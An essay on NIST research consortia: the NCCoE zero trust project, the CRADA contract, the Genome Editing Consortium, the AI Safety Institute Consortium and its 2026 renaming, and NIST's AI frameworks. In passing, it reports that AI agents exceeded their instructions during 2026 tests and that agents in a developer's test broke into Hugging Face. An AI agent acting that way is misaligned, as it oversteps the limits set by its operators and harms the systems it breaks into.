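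NIST reduced the delay by publishing unfinished work. It released drafts on five dates between August 2022 and December 2024, according to *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2024). It also invited comments on one volume in *Open for Public Comment* while the project was still under way. An agency in a hurry could therefore start with a draft less than two years after the call for vendors, if it accepted that the advice might change.

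Another project has taken longer. In December 2022, NIST used a Federal Register notice, *Responding to and Recovering From a Cyberattack* (2022), to ask companies to help show how a factory can recover from a cyberattack. As of January 2026, the NCCoE had not published the first public draft, which it expected to release "in early 2026".

The delay harms the instructions more than the general lessons. Advice to list your equipment, decide who needs access to what and introduce controls gradually will stay useful through several generations of software. But NIST had already published the principles of zero trust in 2020. A working example was supposed to add the details, which go out of date fastest.

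### Whether anyone deploys them

When the centre opened, its four-step process ended with encouraging "rapid, widespread deployment and use" of its solutions. There is little evidence that it has achieved this. In its 2026 portfolio, the NCCoE says that public and private sector organisations use the zero trust guidelines and "several federal agencies" have adopted solutions based on the demonstrations. It does not name the agencies or say what they built.

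This claim is plausible, but it comes from the organisation that produced the guide, and "based on" could mean anything from copying a build to borrowing an idea. Some federal agencies also had to adopt zero trust with or without the guide.

The centre also reports that it has produced more than 250 publications and demonstrated more than 700 products since it opened. Adoption of its work is harder to count, because anyone can download a practice guide and use part of it without telling NIST.

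Researchers could test one claim by Borchert and colleagues, that the guide can save organisations time and resources. They could compare how long the move to zero trust took, and what it cost, at similar organisations with and without the guide. Measuring whether the organisations then suffered fewer attacks would be much harder, for the same reasons as with the Cybersecurity Framework.

### The centre in 2026

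In January 2026 the NCCoE reported 22 active projects and more than 180 formal collaborators. Its portfolio lists two of the 22 as still forming and six as coming to an end, which leaves only 14 in progress. They cover subjects such as mobile driving licences, 5G networks and encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Five of the 22 concern artificial intelligence, including a proposed project on how to identify software agents and control what they may do.

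The portfolio lists the collaborators on eight projects, with about 160 entries in all. Google and Cisco each appear five times, so the centre seems to be counting agreements more than separate organisations in its number of collaborators. These agreements are its main visible resource, since the portfolio does not give a budget or a number of staff.

Only these eight projects have a list of companies and agencies that signed research agreements, and four of the eight were among those ending. Much of the centre's other work is less formal. The centre explores a problem with interested organisations, or helps an industry adapt the Cybersecurity Framework to its needs. This takes fewer resources from everyone involved, but it doesn't test whether products work together.

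Some of the formal projects now include customers as well as vendors. All 24 collaborators on the zero trust project were technology companies, but the project on mobile driving licences includes several state licensing agencies and banks such as Wells Fargo, and the one on water systems includes the utilities Denver Water and WSSC Water. Customers can object when a design is too expensive or too complicated to run, which vendors have less reason to do. Customers could also tell NIST whether they later used what they helped build.

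## The research agreement that members of a NIST consortium sign

The companies in the zero trust project, many of them competitors, lent NIST their products and engineers without payment under a CRADA, a kind of research contract that Congress created in 1986. In the NCCoE's version, members give up patents on the joint work and keep their secrets to themselves, which leaves rivals with less to dispute. But the public has no right to attend a consortium's meetings or read its minutes, a right it normally has with government advisory committees.

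### What Congress allowed in 1986

The Federal Technology Transfer Act of October 1986 let federal laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with companies, universities, state governments and other outside organisations. Mowery's *Using Cooperative Research and Development Agreements as S&T Indicators* describes the CRADA as one of several policy experiments that came out of the "industrial competitiveness crisis" of the 1980s. The U.S. Army's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* lists faster commercialisation of federal technology among its aims.

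The rules are in section 3710a of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. A laboratory may contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, and its partner may contribute all of these and money. The laboratory can keep the money and use it to hire people for the project, without counting them against the agency's staffing limits. But the legal definition of a CRADA excludes "funds to non-Federal parties", so a laboratory can't pay its partner.

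Section 3710a does not give a reason for barring laboratories from paying their partners under a CRADA, but its definition of a CRADA also excludes procurement contracts and cooperative agreements. These are the legal forms for buying something and for funding outside work that serves a public purpose, and they have their own rules. If a laboratory could pay its CRADA partners, it could buy research or hand out subsidies without following those rules. The restriction makes it hard for an organisation to take part if it can't afford to give away its staff's time.

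Congress wanted inventions to reach the market, so a laboratory must offer its partner an option on an exclusive licence within an agreed field to anything the laboratory's employees help to invent. The partner can keep what its own staff invent, and the government normally gets a free licence to use it. The laboratory must also keep the partner's trade secrets confidential. It can withhold the project's results for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential business information had they come from the partner.

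### One text for every member

The NCCoE (2022) has published an example of the contract it uses for consortia. The example is seven pages long, with blanks for the consortium's name and purpose. NIST signs a separate contract with each member, and the text is the same for all members.

Every member signs the same terms, so NIST does not have to negotiate with each company, and a small company knows that a large competitor did not get a better deal. If NIST changes the terms, every member has to accept the change, and NIST can immediately end its agreement with any member that does not sign in time.

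Members make their promises to NIST, not to one another. For example, each promises NIST that it will not reverse-engineer products that other members have lent. The NCCoE's text doesn't specify whether a company could enforce that promise against a rival that broke it.

NIST may use a member's products only for the purpose described in the agreement's one-sentence purpose clause. A broad description lets the project change direction, but members then know less about what they are agreeing to.

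An appendix lists what each side will contribute, including the names of staff, which makes a general offer of help specific enough for NIST to check. However, the parties only have to make "reasonable efforts", and the centre can change the schedule after consulting the members. The contract has no penalty for a company that sends too few engineers, so NIST's main remedy is to end the agreement.

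Members keep ownership of whatever they lend. The contract also overrides any licence that comes with their software, so an engineer who clicks "I agree" during installation doesn't change the terms.

Members have to accept that outside contractors, such as MITRE's engineers, will work on the project. NIST takes no responsibility for the contractors' conduct or for damage to equipment. If a contractor ruined a company's server, the company would have to seek payment from the contractor.

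### Patents, secrets and publication

The NCCoE's contract treats inventions in almost the opposite way from what Congress intended in 1986. The parties declare that they do not intend to invent anything. Any invention they do make goes into the public domain, and neither side may patent it. They also give up copyright in anything they write for the project. Each member "affirmatively declines" the licence option that section 3710a requires laboratories to provide.

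Requiring members to decline the licence option suits a project that aims to publish instructions for anyone to copy, because a patent on a way of connecting two products would hinder copying. But a company that wants to keep the option has to stay out of the consortium. It is debatable whether Congress meant laboratories to set this condition.

Contractors are an exception to the rule against patents. The Bayh-Dole Act lets them keep inventions they make with federal money, and the contract leaves that right intact. A contractor could therefore patent something it invented during the project, while the companies working with it could not.

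The agreement defines proprietary information at length, and then NIST and the member agree not to disclose any to each other. NIST therefore can't leak the member's secrets, because it never receives them, and the member's engineers know to tell NIST only what they would let a competitor hear.

The clause also limits what a consortium can study. Members can show that two products work together, but they can't use the project to examine an unreleased product or a defect that its maker wants to keep secret. Section 3710a would have allowed more, because it protects secrets that a partner shares with a laboratory. The ban applies only between NIST and each member, so two members who needed to exchange secrets would have to arrange that themselves.

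The same article has "Publication" in its title but no terms on publication. NIST's only commitment to publish is in the description of the work, where it promises a free public guide. Members therefore have no contractual right to approve the guide or hold it back, which helps NIST stay independent. But NIST has no deadline and no duty to report which products performed badly. It also states in the contract that it does not evaluate commercial products under the agreement.

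### Publicity, liability and leaving

A member may not use NIST's name in advertising related to the project without written approval. It may use one standard sentence about its participation, which comes with a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse any product. It may also refer to NIST's public reports if it does not imply an endorsement.

That condition is hard to enforce. AppGate's announcement about the zero trust guide did not claim that NIST had endorsed its product, but a customer could easily get that impression. NIST is stricter with its AI consortium. In the *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, it tells members not to make public statements about the consortium beyond the standard sentence, although they can submit a longer piece for clearance.

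Both sides provide everything "as is", and neither is liable for lost profits or other indirect losses. Without this protection, a company might hesitate to lend a product that could fail and disrupt everyone else's work. The clause covers only those who signed, so it does not settle whether an organisation that copied a published design and then suffered a break-in could sue anyone.

Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' written notice without giving a reason. NIST can also end it immediately if a foreign company or government takes control of a member. Easy withdrawal makes joining less risky, but a company can leave halfway through and take its product with it, and the others may have to rebuild the system. Signing is still better evidence of commitment than attending a Cybersecurity Framework workshop, mainly because members have to install something.

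### Why NIST does not use a grant or an advisory committee

A grant would not have suited NIST, because a grant pays the recipient and NIST wanted companies to contribute their own products and staff. Buying the products would have made NIST a customer choosing among vendors, which would have made it hard to claim to be neutral. Companies also tend to be wary of doing research under procurement contracts, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Alternative Agreements for Research and Development with NASA*.

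An advisory committee is a closer alternative. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, explain that these committees let experts and affected parties exchange policy ideas and make recommendations to the government. The Act requires openness in ways that section 3710a does not. The eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) contains the current rules.

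| | Advisory committee set up by an agency | NIST consortium under a CRADA |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | The agency publishes its reasons for needing the committee and files a charter with Congress | NIST publishes a notice inviting letters of interest |
| Membership | The agency must seek a fair balance of viewpoints | NIST selects organisations by what they can contribute |
| Meetings | Open to the public, normally with at least seven days' notice, unless the agency cites a legal ground for closing them | Section 3710a does not require open meetings |
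| Records | The committee keeps detailed minutes, and the public can see its records without a freedom of information request | Freedom of information law applies, but NIST must protect partners' secrets and can withhold some results for up to five years |
| Duration | Two years, unless the agency renews it or a statute sets another term | Until the date in the agreement |

Signing a CRADA does not by itself exempt a group from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Section 3710a contains no such exemption, and the rules do not include research consortia in their examples of groups outside the Act. The best argument for excluding consortia is the definition of an advisory committee, which is a group that an agency sets up or uses "for the purpose of obtaining the group's advice or recommendations". The companies in the zero trust project installed products and made them work together, which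 on a natural reading of the definition is research rather than advice.

Some of the listed examples also help NIST. The Act does not cover meetings where people give individual advice, or where an agency helps the private sector write guidance for itself. The example of committees that are mainly "operational" is less useful than it sounds, because the rules reserve the word for functions that a statute or presidential directive specifically authorises, such as carrying out government policy. NIST could argue that section 3710a authorises its research, but installing a firewall in a laboratory is not much like carrying out policy.

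Whether a consortium is an advisory committee depends on what it does. If NIST regularly asked members to agree on recommendations about government policy, the group would look like an advisory committee whatever contract they had signed. Outsiders already confuse the two. For example, Federal News Network's *Special consortium offers AI-safety advice to government* called the AI consortium an "advisory group".

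A consortium that falls outside the Act can work faster and discuss unfinished results in private, but nobody has to check whether its members include customers or critics. NIST usually publishes drafts for comment, which makes up for some of this, though readers can't see which options the members rejected before a draft appeared.

### The Genome Editing Consortium

NIST has used CRADAs for consortia on concrete, fingerprint scanners and mouse cells. Another, the Genome Editing Consortium, works on techniques for changing the DNA of living cells at a chosen place, for example to treat an inherited disease. These techniques can also change DNA elsewhere by mistake, so the developer of a treatment has to find out whether the intended change happened and what else changed.

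NIST scientist Samantha Maragh began working on the consortium in 2016 (Proffitt, 2022, *ISO Releases Standard Genome Editing Vocabulary*). NIST announced it in January 2018, after workshops and talks with companies about what they needed to measure (NIST, 2018). Members pay at least $20,000 a year or contribute something of equal value. NIST (2024) raised the fee to $25,000 from January 2026 and extended the consortium for as long as its research plan requires.

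The rest of the terms resemble the NCCoE's. An organisation sends a letter of interest, signs the same CRADA as everyone else, and shares no proprietary information. In return, it gets a place on the steering committee and early access to the consortium's tools, as NIST explains on the consortium's website.

The consortium had more than 40 members when CRISPR Medicine News interviewed Maragh for *Harmonising the Community of Genome Editing with the First Set of Standardised Terms*. They include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates gene therapies in the United States and joined in 2021. Companies that develop treatments can therefore work on measurements alongside the agency that will later judge their evidence.

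The consortium has three working groups, on vocabulary, data and measurement. The vocabulary group finished first. It drafted a list of terms, which NIST released for public comment and then offered to a committee of ISO, the international standards body, where it could serve as an advanced draft, according to CRISPR Medicine News' *creating the common language of genome editing*. ISO published the resulting 42-term vocabulary in November 2021, almost four years after NIST announced the consortium.

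NIST defines an "edit" as a change at a specific location in the genome. Under that definition, CAR-T, a cancer treatment that adds genes to immune cells, does not count as editing if it doesn't matter where the genes land.

"Specificity" is the extent to which an editing tool acts only on its intended target. NIST adds in a note that anyone who uses the word should define the procedure and the target, report the measured result, and give the limits of detection. Those limits matter because a crude test can make an imprecise tool look precise. If a test cannot detect changes in fewer than 5 percent of DNA copies, a clean result does not rule out mistakes in 4 percent of them.

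Maragh told Proffitt that once ISO had published the standard, the goal was to get people to use it. The vocabulary also needs maintenance, and a second edition of ISO's *Biotechnology — Genome editing — Part 1* is in preparation.

The data group is working on common formats and working out which details laboratories should record about an experiment so that others can interpret the results. The measurement group has the hardest task, which is to find out how well existing tests detect changes in DNA. For its first study, NIST mixed DNA or cells from people whose genomes scientists had already mapped in great detail. NIST and expert laboratories checked the mixtures before NIST sent them to the participants. NIST told them which positions in the DNA to examine, but not whose genomes it had used, which variants were present or how common they were.

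If a variant is present in exactly 1 percent of the DNA copies in a sample, a laboratory that reports 3 percent has made an error of known size, and one that reports nothing has missed the variant. The real samples contained variants at frequencies from about 0.1 percent to tens of percent, with two optional samples below that range. The variants ranged from a single changed letter of DNA to insertions and deletions of tens of thousands of letters. Participants used their normal methods, which involved six kinds of technology.

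NIST's *Day 2* (2023) lists the study's first results on the agenda of a public workshop in November 2023. By March 2025 NIST was still verifying and analysing the data, and planned to publish when the study ended. A second project, to make cell lines with known changes that laboratories can use as controls, was also unfinished. After seven years, the consortium had delivered a vocabulary but not yet the reference samples that would let laboratories check their tests.

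Members used the study in their marketing before the final results were out. Mission Bio cited the initial results in a press release about a testing product it had just put on sale.

The consortium met for two days in June 2025. NIST's *Genome Editing Consortium Workshop* (2025) lists a public workshop on the first day and a closed meeting for members on the second. An advisory committee would have needed a specific legal ground to close the second day. The consortium comes closer to collective advice than the zero trust project does, because members sit on a steering committee and propose new subjects for NIST to work on. One defence is that they are helping to plan research that they will also carry out and pay for.

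### Why agreeing how to measure is different

The Cybersecurity Framework lists results an organisation might aim for, and an NCCoE guide describes systems that might achieve them. A measurement standard lets people find out whether a method worked and lets laboratories compare their results. In most fields, this comparison requires shared reference materials, according to *Extensive sequencing of seven human genomes to characterize benchmark reference materials*. Regulators also rely on these materials because they need an objective way to check companies' claims.

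A reference sample also stays useful longer than instructions for particular products, which become outdated as the products change. A DNA sample with a known variant can test a machine invented after NIST prepared the sample.

Competitors may find it easier to agree on a test than on whose product is best, but they do not always want a test. In the dispute over version 1.1 of the Cybersecurity Framework, some companies feared regulation. Developers of gene therapies already have to satisfy the FDA, so a trusted test probably makes that easier. NIST also had a technical advantage in genome editing, because it could prepare samples for which it already knew the correct results, whereas nobody can build a company network with a known amount of cybersecurity risk for auditors to measure.

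In the United States, the FDA decides how many unintended changes to a patient's DNA are acceptable when a company asks to sell a therapy. The answer depends on where the changes are, how ill the patient is and what other treatments exist, so even a very accurate test would not be enough to determine it.

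## What the AI Safety Institute Consortium copied from the earlier cases

On 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence, NIST invited organisations to join the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC). NIST could move this fast because it recruited members much as its NCCoE already recruited vendors, and signed them up with the same kind of contract. AISIC's stated purpose, a "new measurement science" for AI, is closer to that of the Genome Editing Consortium. But NIST did not copy the public drafting of the Cybersecurity Framework, and by 2026 outsiders still had little idea what AISIC had produced.

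### From an executive order to 200 members

The order gave NIST several tasks, including developing guidance on authenticating content and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do. In its press release, NIST (2023) said it would "rely heavily on engagement with industry and relevant stakeholders" to carry them out. The consortium was to be a core part of the new AI Safety Institute, a centre within NIST that the government had announced the day before at a summit in Britain.

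NIST planned an opening workshop for 17 November and asked for letters of interest by 2 December, a deadline it later extended to 15 January 2024. On 8 February, just over three months after the first invitation, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium with more than 200 members.

Part of this speed came from skipping the consultation that preceded recruiting in the earlier cases. The NCCoE publishes a draft project description and takes comments before it recruits anyone, and the Genome Editing Consortium began with workshops on what companies needed to measure. For AISIC, NIST described the invitation as "the initial step". NIST did have an agenda, which it took from the order and from a roadmap for its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in January 2023. But people who wanted to influence the plan for the consortium could do so only after NIST had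 begun recruiting.

| | Zero trust project | Genome Editing Consortium | AISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About two years of discussion, then a draft for comment | Workshops and talks with companies | An executive order three days earlier |
| What members bring | Products already on sale | Money or a contribution of equal value | Expertise, products, data or AI models |
| Annual fee | None in the NCCoE's example contract | $20,000 at first, or the equivalent | $1,000 |
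| Members | 24 companies | More than 40 | More than 200 at launch, later more than 280 |
| Intended result | A free guide to building the systems | A vocabulary, data formats and reference samples | Nine areas of work, most of them guidance and methods |

VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* is the source for the AISIC fee. If all 200 launch members had paid it, NIST would have received about $200,000 a year, which would cover little of a project this size. The unpaid staff time that membership requires is a bigger burden than the fee. Microsoft can easily spare that time, but a small charity may not be able to.

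### Who got in

Applying was easy. NIST's official notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), required each organisation to state its intended role, its expertise, and the products, data or services it would use. NIST's current web form collects much the same information, and NIST estimates that it takes about five minutes to fill in. More than 600 organisations sent letters in the first round. This shows wide interest, but letters that took so little effort don't show that the senders were ready to assign staff to the work.

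NIST said it would choose members on a first-come, first-served basis, as the NCCoE does. That rule suited the zero trust project, where NIST had a list of components to fill. In the AISIC notice, NIST again said that work would begin once the letters covered "all the necessary components and capabilities". But this time it listed 17 areas of expertise, from AI metrology (the science of measurement) to psychometrics and economic analysis, rather than components. It also asked for things like AI models and meeting space, and it is hard to say when a list like that is complete.

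AISIC grew to more than 280 members, still fewer than half the number of organisations that had written to NIST in the first round. Some applicants may have lost interest or decided not to sign the contract. NIST probably did not select members only by the order in which their letters arrived, at least by 2026, when it said it screened all applicants under its internal procedures. It also planned to review new letters in batches about twice a year, which makes the exact order of arrival less important.

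The launch members included most of the leading American AI developers. *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* (Crouse, 2024) names Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Apple, Nvidia and others. Universities and civil society groups joined too. Crouse noted that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, was not on the list, but did not report whether it had applied. The launch total may slightly overstate how many had signed, since NIST published statements from "current and provisional members".

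NIST could not have forced these companies to join, so their membership is some evidence that they saw it as neutral. NIST had encouraged this view by citing its long record of working with the public and private sectors. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that industry, government and civil society had to work together to develop common standards. But membership was cheap and gave companies a chance to influence guidance that might later affect them, so even a company that doubted NIST's neutrality had good reason to join.

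NIST stopped taking letters in response to its open call after 15 January 2024. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), as updated in June 2025, still described the call as closed to new letters. NIST invited new members again in May 2026, so an organisation that started working on AI evaluation in the spring of 2024 had to wait about two years to apply.

Individuals can't join the consortium. In the cipher competition, a researcher without an institution could publish an attack and NIST would have to consider it. The Cybersecurity Framework's workshops were also open to anyone who registered. An independent researcher who finds a flaw in an AI test can still tell NIST about it, but can't take part in the consortium's discussions without joining a member organisation's team.

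### Which terms NIST kept

NIST posted an evaluation copy of the AISIC agreement for applicants. Both AISIC and the NCCoE's consortia use a CRADA, so NIST could rely on a law in force since 1986. The NCCoE cites only that law in its example contract, but for AISIC, NIST also cited its general powers and a more recent section of the U.S. Code on artificial intelligence. NIST also added a separate agreement, offered at its discretion, for organisations that the law does not allow to sign a CRADA.

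NIST made the same addition outside AI a year later, when it announced a consortium on measuring the contents of dietary supplements. In that agreement, NIST also distinguishes members that can legally sign a CRADA from those that can't. The supplements consortium is about measurement, as AISIC is, and NIST again cites its general powers. AISIC therefore seems to belong to a wider group of NIST research consortia, rather than being simply a copy of the NCCoE's.

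Some terms are almost word for word the same. For example, the AI consortium's amended 2026 agreement repeats the NCCoE's statement that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium".

NIST also kept the rule that each contract must name everyone who will take part. In the AI consortium, this includes people who help only informally or for a short time. To add someone, a member needs an amendment prepared by NIST, and the new person can't start until both sides have signed it. This is a reasonable precaution in a laboratory where 24 companies have installed equipment, but in a consortium of 280 organisations it could easily delay work that is mostly discussion.

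### What a measurement science needs from the contract

The NCCoE wrote its contract for projects that connect products, and NIST can see whether the connected products work. AISIC members could offer expertise instead of products, in subjects such as AI governance. NIST can check whether an expert attended a meeting, but judging whether the expert contributed anything useful is much harder.

The consortium's intended results were also less definite than those of an NCCoE project, which ends with a guide to a particular set of working systems. In the AISIC notice, NIST listed nine areas of work, with no dates. They included guidance on "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), benchmarks for potentially harmful capabilities, criteria for the skills AI workers need, and exploration of how people make sense of AI in different contexts. Much of this resembles the Cybersecurity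 Framework more than an engineering project, but NIST gave the work to members under contract instead of doing it in workshops that anyone could attend.

This also makes AISIC harder to distinguish from an advisory committee. The companies in the zero trust project were installing software, while AISIC's members were to help develop guidance, which is closer to giving advice.

A more basic difficulty is that NIST's statement about not evaluating commercial products fits badly with the consortium's purpose. To find out whether a test of AI systems works, researchers have to try it on AI systems, and the most capable ones are commercial products. In the 2023 notice, NIST proposed to evaluate "test systems and prototypes", which avoids ranking members' products and probably made it easier for competitors to join. But a test that works on a prototype may not work on a much more capable model.

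NIST has tested leading models under separate agreements with their developers. *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Waters, 2024) reported two of these. In May 2026 the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. A company is unlikely to share such a model with 280 organisations, many of them its competitors. Consortium members may therefore be developing test methods without seeing how well those methods work on the models that matter most.

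The Genome Editing Consortium also had a better starting point, because NIST could prepare DNA samples for which it knew the correct results. AI researchers have no equivalent sample for questions such as how much a chatbot would help a criminal, so they first have to agree on what to measure and what would count as a correct result. The science was still at an early stage in 2026, when one of the AI consortium's groups had the task of identifying "gaps, barriers and open questions" in AI evaluation.

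### What the public can see

In the 2023 notice, NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". The Cybersecurity Framework had set a high standard for openness, because NIST published its drafts and the disputes over them for anyone to follow.

AISIC left no comparable record. In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it had been unclear what the group was doing. Members may still have done work, and NIST published AI documents for public comment during the same period. But an outsider could not easily tell which members had worked on what, or which ideas they had rejected.

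Private meetings alone don't explain the lack of information. The Genome Editing Consortium also closes some of its meetings, but its draft vocabulary was open to public comment. The NCCoE released early drafts of its zero trust guide. NIST could have published similar interim results from AISIC without opening every meeting or revealing any company's secrets.

NIST's own account of the results is very short. In February 2024, NIST described AISIC as bringing organisations together to develop "science-based and empirically backed guidelines and standards" and laying "the foundation for AI safety across the world". In its May 2026 press release, NIST described the consortium's past work in almost the same words, except that the number of organisations had risen from 200 to 280 and the foundation was now for "global AI metrology". NIST restated the original goal there without naming any guideline,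 test or dataset that members had completed.

The work also seems to have stalled. NIST says the consortium's work began in January 2024, but in July 2026 it expected activities to "resume in earnest" the following month. It was also "restarting" a group on chemical and biological security.

The new plan divides the work among six task groups, and some of them closely resemble parts of the earlier projects:

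- One group will write "zero drafts", early versions of standards on testing AI systems, and submit them to private standards bodies. The Genome Editing Consortium did much the same when it offered its vocabulary to ISO.
- Another will produce templates for documenting datasets, models and tests, which is similar to the genome consortium's work on recording experiments.
- The group on gaps in evaluation methods has a task like that of the smart grid panel, which looked for missing standards.
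- A fourth will help develop tools for ARIA, NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- A fifth will work with IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, on problems such as false information and leaks of sensitive data from language models.
- The restarted group will share methods of evaluating AI that bear on chemical and biological security.

Outsiders can look for a finished template or a draft standard, so these plans should be easier to check than the nine areas of 2023. However, NIST says it will give the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, to members. In its current call for members, NIST still describes the consortium as a "hub for interested parties to work together", but it has removed the words "open and transparent" from that sentence.

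### The renaming of May 2026

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed AISIC the NIST AI Consortium and changed its purpose, citing an executive order from January 2025 and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of that July (NIST, 2026). The consortium would still develop a new measurement science, but to promote "the development and use of AI" rather than the "safe and trustworthy AI" specified in the 2023 notice. By October 2026 NIST had also dropped seven of the 17 areas of expertise from its call for members, including AI safety, fairness and red-teaming, and added security vulnerabilities. It had also replaced "artificial intelligence" throughout with "super intelligence", the government's new term for the same thing. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The smart grid panel had an elected board that could have argued about a new direction,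 whereas a member of the AI consortium could only sign or leave. This arrangement let NIST keep hundreds of members and adapt to new priorities without starting again. NIST also said that much of the earlier work would continue, and chemical and biological security is still on the agenda. But the contract that had allowed NIST to set up a safety consortium in three months also allowed it to remove safety from the consortium's name and stated purpose under the next administration, so companies and charities that joined to work on AI safety had no guarantee that this work would continue.

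## NIST's AI documents drafted by the same method, 2021–2026

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after repeating most of the procedure it had used for the Cybersecurity Framework. It moved much faster in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were exceeding their instructions during tests. NIST went from a workshop on AI incidents to ten finished practices in five months, apparently without a public draft. A third document, on measuring how much AI increases what people can do, was still a draft in late November 2026. In each case, NIST had fewer established practices to collect than it had in 2013.

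| | Cybersecurity Framework | AI Risk Management Framework | Practices for AI incidents | Draft on measuring uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | One year | 18 months | Five months from the workshop | Unfinished |
| Openness | Five workshops and public drafts | Three workshops and public drafts | One workshop, then feedback from consortium members | 90 days of public comment |
| Contributors | Mostly companies and trade associations | More than 240 organisations | Over 400 workshop participants, a consortium task group, two security agencies | Anyone who comments |
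| Settled practice | Many existing standards | Few agreed ways to measure AI risk | Long experience of cyberattacks, little of runaway agents | Very little |

### The AI Risk Management Framework

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems. NIST published a request for information in July 2021 and held its first workshop that October. It followed with a concept paper in December, a full draft and a second workshop in March 2022, another draft in August and a third workshop in October. Version 1.0 of the framework came out on 26 January 2023, less than a month after Congress's deadline.

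When NIST released the framework, it counted about 400 sets of comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations, a response similar in scale to the one in 2013. Anyone could read the drafts and object to them. NIST also had half a year longer to develop this framework than it had for the Cybersecurity Framework.

The AI framework has four functions. Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying software that picks out urgent X-rays:

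- Govern covers policies and responsibilities, such as who at the hospital may approve the software and who answers for its mistakes.
- Map covers the setting. The hospital works out what the software is for, who will rely on it and which patients an error could harm.
- Measure covers testing. Staff check how often the software misses an urgent case, and whether it misses more of them in some groups of patients.
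- Manage covers what to do about the results, which could mean restricting the software, asking the vendor to fix it or not using it at all.

NIST took this structure from the Cybersecurity Framework. The AI framework's functions divide into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, and most subcategories describe a result without giving a method. The two frameworks share some outcomes. The Cybersecurity Framework's Core begins with an inventory of the organisation's devices, and the AI framework's Govern function includes "Mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". The AI version is slightly weaker, because an organisation could have a mechanism for making an inventory but let the inventory go badly out of date.

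NIST kept the Profiles too. It again set no pass mark, and it left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST later seems to have borrowed from the AI framework for the Cybersecurity Framework, which gained a Govern function a year after the AI framework had one.

NIST had much less established practice to draw on for AI than for cybersecurity. It had derived the Cybersecurity Framework's subcategories from existing standards, but the AI framework's Core contains no references to such standards. NIST put suggested actions and further reading in a separate online playbook, which it could update as the field developed. Engineers could look up an established control for making an inventory of computers, but experts still disputed the methods for measuring whether a model was fair.

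NIST acknowledged this problem in the framework, listing the lack of consensus on reliable measurement methods among the main difficulties of managing AI risk. Measure is nevertheless the largest function, with 22 of the 72 subcategories. NIST could write so much about an immature subject because it asked organisations to choose and document their own measures. One subcategory covers risks that an organisation will not or cannot measure, as long as it records them. Choi's objection to the Cybersecurity Framework, that it leaves the important choices to the organisation it is meant to guide, applies at least as strongly here.

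States soon gave companies a reason to use the framework, as Ohio had done for the Cybersecurity Framework. Under a 2024 Colorado law, a company that found and fixed a violation could defend itself by showing that it otherwise followed NIST's AI framework or a comparable one. A 2025 Texas law made following NIST's generative AI supplement one way to qualify for a defence. These laws are evidence that legislators had no better document to cite. They don't indicate how many companies manage AI risk differently because of the framework, and nobody has shown that it reduced harm.

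The framework also became a political issue after it was published. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST still listed the framework first among its AI projects in workshop slides from January 2026, and described its purpose as managing risks to "individuals, organizations, and society" (NIST, 2026).

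### The workshop on AI incidents

The Action Plan also gave NIST the new task of preparing the teams that respond to cyberattacks for failures of AI. NIST was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to bring AI into those teams' standards and practices. It held a workshop on the subject in Maryland on 14 May 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, more than 400 people took part, from government, industry, universities, standards organisations and civil society.

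NIST listed speakers from Amazon's cloud business, Google and the security company CrowdStrike, along with the head of a public database of AI incidents and a researcher from Japan's AI safety institute. The panel on AI agents included someone from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Within months, agents in a developer's test broke into Hugging Face.

One of NIST's stated aims for the day was to present a roadmap for standards on AI incidents, and the opening talk already proposed two lines of work. In 2013, by contrast, NIST analysed the answers to its request for information before proposing even an outline. But the afternoon included discussion groups on both lines of work, and in the opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) asked participants whether the existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were really any different.

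The AI developers' main contribution came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which they share information about threats and dangerous capabilities. In its slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum distinguished voluntary sharing among developers, researchers and governments from formal reports to an authority. It warned against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties and deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. Companies had raised a similar worry about the Cybersecurity Framework, fearing that a regulator would use voluntary information against them. The worry is reasonable, but it also suits companies that would rather not report.

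### An incident with no outside attacker

Raunak and Cihon divided AI incidents into two kinds. In the first, somebody attacks an AI system, for example by stealing the model or corrupting its training data. In the second, an AI system causes harm because someone misuses it or it malfunctions.

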